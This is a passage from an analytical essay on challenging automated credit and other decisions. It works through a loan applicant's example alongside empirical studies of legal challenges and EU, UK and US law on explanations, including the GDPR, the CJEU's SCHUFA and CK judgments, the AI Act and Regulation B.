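Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts outside the model's inputs that would change which decision is right. For example, a student accused of cheating can show her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Similarly, Ana might have a brother who will guarantee her loan. Perhaps 70 per cent of people whose data match hers repay, but 95 per cent of those who also have a guarantor do.

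The justification is the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947: people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. According to Theorem 6, which is meant to support this principle, if a lender makes the best possible predictions from the facts it has, considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. A wrong decision here means refusing someone who would have repaid or approving someone who would not.

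The proof works for a threshold of 50 per cent but not for some others. Take 100 applicants with identical data, 82 of whom would repay. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the lender approves them all and makes 18 wrong decisions. It then learns that 50 of them have guarantors. Of those 50, 45 would repay (90 per cent), compared with 37 of the other 50 (74 per cent). The lender now approves only those with guarantors, so it wrongly approves 5 applicants and wrongly refuses 37, making 42 wrong decisions.

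The principle still holds if we weight errors by their cost. A threshold of 80 per cent makes sense for a lender that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. With defaults weighted four to one, its errors cost 18 × 4 = 72 without the extra evidence and 5 × 4 + 37 = 57 with it. The lender is better off with the evidence, but it refuses 37 people who would have repaid, up from none.

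The principle of considering all the evidence also needs a legal limit. If members of group B repaid loans less often, Ana's ethnicity would be evidence too, and a lender that followed the principle would have to count it against her.

In practice, the lender may have no data on guarantors. Ana would then have to argue that her guarantor makes enough difference to change the decision, and the lender would have to take into account that refused applicants mention only what helps them.

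### Evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked at what people had when they challenged automated decisions in practice. The study distinguishes five ways a challenge can fail:

- The person gets no reason for the decision.
- She gets a reason but no evidence with which to check it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She can appeal, but the reviewers have no clear standards.
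- She wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 by searching legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys and journalism. Each case had to involve a harmful decision in which an algorithm played a material part, and a formal challenge to that decision. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

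"Full" access to evidence meant the challengers had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. "Partial" access meant they had outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the decided cases, 93 per cent of those with some access succeeded, compared with 9 per cent of those without. The six that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, which Section 230, an American law, largely shields from liability for what users post. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among challengers with access, 94 per cent succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

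Stewart warns that this doesn't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, companies facing damaging evidence settle, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. The coding adds to the problem. One person did all of it, and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, and as having none if their claims stayed general. This made strong cases more likely to be counted as having access.

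The bottom row has so few failures that individual cases matter. At least three were brought by Uber or Lyft drivers and failed because of arbitration agreements, so the problem was closer to a lack of a forum than a lack of evidence. The successes include a hiring tool that Amazon dropped after an internal audit. Stewart's tables also give two different counts, 11 and 13, for the cases without access that had ended. The study is good evidence that people rarely win with an explanation alone, but the size of the gap it found is unreliable.

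### What people say they would need

Court records leave out people who never complain. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read an invented letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and said it used AI to find suspects, as Amsterdam had planned to do. Participants then saw details of the system, including a list of the factors that had raised the suspicion, with the street listed first.

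All participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list did not give the reason. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Participants wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and to see the proof. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question how the city had built the system.

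Some participants began to doubt the system itself when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, because this would be hard to prove. Any approach that relies on the accused person to supply overruling evidence has this problem. Participants agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought people could challenge the system, as opposed to one decision, more effectively as a group, because they could compare cases and spot repeated errors. All 21 participants had university degrees and were reacting to an imaginary letter, and a few admitted that they wouldn't normally have read the details. The study therefore shows what such people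 might ask for, but it doesn't show whether getting it would help them win.

### Three questions for Ana

Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a few questions with a case worker's help. They suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the questions over different kinds of factors. A summary of the features that usually matter most could help people choose.

Suppose Ana may submit three altered forms and learn only whether the lender would approve each one. She already has its letter saying that 8 more income would have been just enough, so she knows that she needs 46 in district 1. She keeps her debt at 12 and asks about district 0:

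1. With an income of 38, the lender would approve her. Her address alone made the difference.
2. With an income of 34, it would refuse her.
3. With an income of 36, it would approve her.

Outside district 1, then, the minimum income she would need is above 34 and at most 36. Assuming that more income never counts against anyone, living in district 1 raises the income she needs by at least 10 but less than 12. If the first answer had been a refusal, as it would be at the stricter lender, she would have done better to use the other two questions to test a different suspicion.

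Ana might never have thought to ask about her address. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor whose patient has unexplained headaches. Although the patient knows her own life best, the doctor knows which parts of it to ask about. A case worker might also know that most people in district 1 belong to group B.

The case worker would be even more useful after seeing several clients. If Cleo asked only whether a different address would have got her the loan, the answer would be no. But a case worker who had already seen Ana's results would know to ask how much income Cleo would need in each district, and would find the same penalty.

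### Secrets, gaming and staff time

If the lender had returned scores instead of decisions, Ana's first question would have revealed the 10-point deduction. But if she knew that the model simply added up its inputs, she could have worked out the whole formula with three questions, by changing her district, income and debt one at a time and comparing each score with her original 22.

Stewart proposes a similar right to ask 50 questions and argues that this is too few to reconstruct a complicated model. That may be true of a large neural network, but many important models are simpler. RisCanvi combines 43 features in a weighted sum and converts the result into a probability. If each feature enters as a single number, 43 exact probabilities, plus the person's own, would reveal all the weights. An organisation could protect its formula by returning only decisions or rounded scores, but the person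 would then learn less from each question. Privacy is another reason to limit the number of questions, since the methods that protect other people's data fail without a limit.

People might use the answers to game the system. Stewart replies that civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of applicants who differ in a characteristic such as race, and that the feared abuse never happened. The comparison is imperfect because those testers weren't trying to rent the flat, whereas Ana wants the loan. For fraud detection, where a cheat could learn how to escape notice, Stewart would let only licensed representatives ask the questions. Companies could cheat too, by recognising test questions and answering them with a harmless model, so regulators would need to check unannounced.

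Staff time may be the largest cost. Stewart bases an estimate on disputes over American credit records. There are about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers, and each costs $5 to $10. But a case worker who understands lending, law and statistics would cost more than $10 per case. Yurrita and colleagues point out that public agencies often lack the staff to give people the attention they ask for. Stewart suggests automatically running a standard set of 10 to 15 tests on request, which would be much cheaper. Those tests would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but could easily leave out Ana's district.

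Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. That is too strict if it means providing a case worker for every refused credit card application. But showing people their records costs little, and a lender can train its 200 models once and run every applicant through them. Case workers cost money for each person they help, so it makes sense to provide them first for decisions as serious as a mortgage or a prison release.

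## What does the law require an explanation to show?

Ana's lender is unlikely to give her a case worker or let her question its model unless a law requires it. The lender operates in the European Union, so the first law to check is the EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### The right of access

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that software makes on its own and that significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

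The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in neither article. The recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether anyone had a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered much of that question in two judgments.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA sent her score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

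In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, would not have to give applicants information about its logic, and the bank generally would not have that information.

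After this judgment, an explanation must include more than the score. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that she needed 30 points and had 22, but the scoring company may have the reason she fell 8 points short, and she can now ask it.

The CJEU also quoted a German statute that prohibited scores calculated only from addresses, required companies to notify people before using their address in a score, and required the data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction. The prohibition would not cover Ana's formula, which also uses income and debt. But the notice would have alerted her to the use of her district, and the relevance requirement would have given her a reason to ask for the repayment figures behind the deduction. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

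### A telephone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information.

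CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information she had received. She had good reason to check it, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the agency's actual assessment had led to the refusal.

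In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it.

But the judges did not require everything on the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

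### Contrasts, rules or the mechanism?

The judgment therefore allows contrastive explanations, but it also refers to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism". The judges can't have meant the mechanism in full detail, since they rejected a description of every step. Their requirement is closer to Vredenburgh's demand for the high-level rules behind a decision. Ana's lender could meet this requirement by telling her that it subtracts half her debt from her income, and that applicants from district 1 need 40 points instead of 30.

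A single counterfactual explanation would probably not meet the CJEU's standard, because it can leave out data that the lender used. A lender would come much closer by varying each input in turn and reporting the results.

Even then, Cleo might learn only that a different address would not have changed her refusal. But the judges gave a credit profile as an example of the "result" of processing, and in the SCHUFA case they had treated a score as a decision. Cleo can therefore argue that the explanation must also cover changes in her score, which would reveal the deduction.

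The explanation must also cover what was "actually applied", so if the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a lender could not rely on a plausible explanation from a language model, or on a simplified copy of its own model, if either misdescribed how the lender had used the applicant's data.

This standard could expose several kinds of systematic error. If a European agency averaged people's annual incomes as Robodebt did, it would have to disclose the averaging, because that is how it used their data. The standard is less useful when a system predicts the wrong thing. A patient might learn that a hospital's software predicted her future costs, but not why cost was a poor measure of need.

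The judges pointed to a different part of Article 15 for mistakes in the record, one that gives people access to the data itself. They also noted that data an organisation generates about a person can count as personal data. Aisha could therefore ask for the debt-to-income ratio the bank calculated, as well as the income and debt figures it used.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence that can overturn a decision. The clearest is the right to access records, and the right to give one's point of view would let Ana mention her guarantor. It is harder to find a right to know how many equally accurate models would have approved her.

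Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company can't decide this alone. The CJEU held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The authority or court could therefore study a formula that CK never sees. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The same process applies to other people's data, so an applicant may have to depend on a judge to compare her with someone like Ben.

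These rules may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a change to Article 22 that *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, described as weakening that article. According to EDRi, an early draft by the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

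### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a loan officer considers a model's recommendation but makes the decision themselves. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a person ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

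The decision must affect her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is likely to be used mainly for decisions that involve both software and a human.

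An explanation of the system's role could show Ana whether the officer simply followed the recommendation. The "main elements" may be less useful. Huang and Grote argued that a small penalty for ethnicity can decide an application without being the main reason for the refusal. Such a penalty might not count as a main element, though a large one would be more likely to appear.

The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It may therefore not cover a calculation that follows only rules that people wrote, such as Robodebt's averaging or Ana's formula, however much harm the calculation does.

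It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will apply to the Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

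A lender could argue that its system can't legally be high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article. The applicant's reading fits the timetable better, but the dates alone don't prove it right.

Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act will also generally exempt high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that starts using a flawed system before the postponed date and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86.

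Keeping a human involved does not take a system off the high-risk list, according to the draft official guidelines summarised in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026). This should prevent lenders from avoiding the rules by having an officer approve the model's recommendations.

Other parts of the Act are more promising than Article 86 for revealing patterns across groups. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the amendments let organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Ana's lender, which doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, might then be able to find out that its deduction falls mainly on group B, though the amendments don't require it to check. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also go through the authorities that supervise AI systems to request documentation that the Act requires.

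The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends Britain's version of the GDPR to permit more automated decisions. When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The safeguards don't specify that this information must include a contrast or describe the mechanism. British courts may take the CJEU's two judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

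### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give applicants specific reasons, or to tell applicants that they can request those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that she failed to meet its internal standards.

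The regulation's official commentary suggests ways to find the principal reasons in a points system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an American lender used Ana's formula, and 30 per cent of the applicants who just passed lived in district 1:

| | Income | Debt | District | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 38 | −6 | −10 | 22 |
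| Average for those who just passed | 41 | −6 | −3 | 32 |
| Ana's shortfall | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

By this method, Ana's district is the first reason for her refusal and her income is the second. This explanation is contrastive because it compares her with successful applicants, but it doesn't tell her what change would have been enough for approval, as a counterfactual explanation would. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

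For Cleo, however, this notice of principal reasons could expose a penalty that a counterfactual would miss. She would be 7 points short on both income and district, so the lender would have to name both, even though a different address alone would not have got her the loan.

The method still depends on who else applied. If nine in ten of the people who barely passed lived in district 1, and their average income was 45 and their average debt was unchanged, Ana would be 7 points short on income and 1 point short on district. Her notice would then list income first, although the lender would have treated her the same as before. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average for all applicants, which could put the reasons in another order.

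The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It took the position that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, and can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if that wasn't the real reason. The circulars interpret existing law, so withdrawing them would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons.

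An accurate reason may still be hard to challenge. Stewart gives the example of an applicant who learns that she had "insufficient credit history" but can't verify the assessment or compare her treatment with other people's. A notice that named Ana's district would at least give her something specific to investigate, though she would still need facts about the people who live there.

### Group figures instead of individual reasons

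New York City's Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach. Before an employer uses certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions, an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it will use the tool, but it doesn't have to explain why it rejected a particular candidate.

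The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law doesn't cover loans, but the example of Ana's lender shows why comparing scores is useful. When applicants had 24, 28 or 44 points before the deduction, the lender approved exactly a third of each group, so comparing selection rates would not reveal the penalty. But 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. The audit would therefore detect the penalty even though it never decided an application. It would not identify the district as the cause or show whether the penalty was justified.

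The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers, which could conceal large gaps in particular jobs, as pooling did in the pymetrics study.

The required categories omit some characteristics, including age. Stewart describes a case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software systematically rejected applicants over 55. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law discovered the pattern by examining results across many applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. New York's required audit also compares results across many applicants, but it would not have had to compare them by age.
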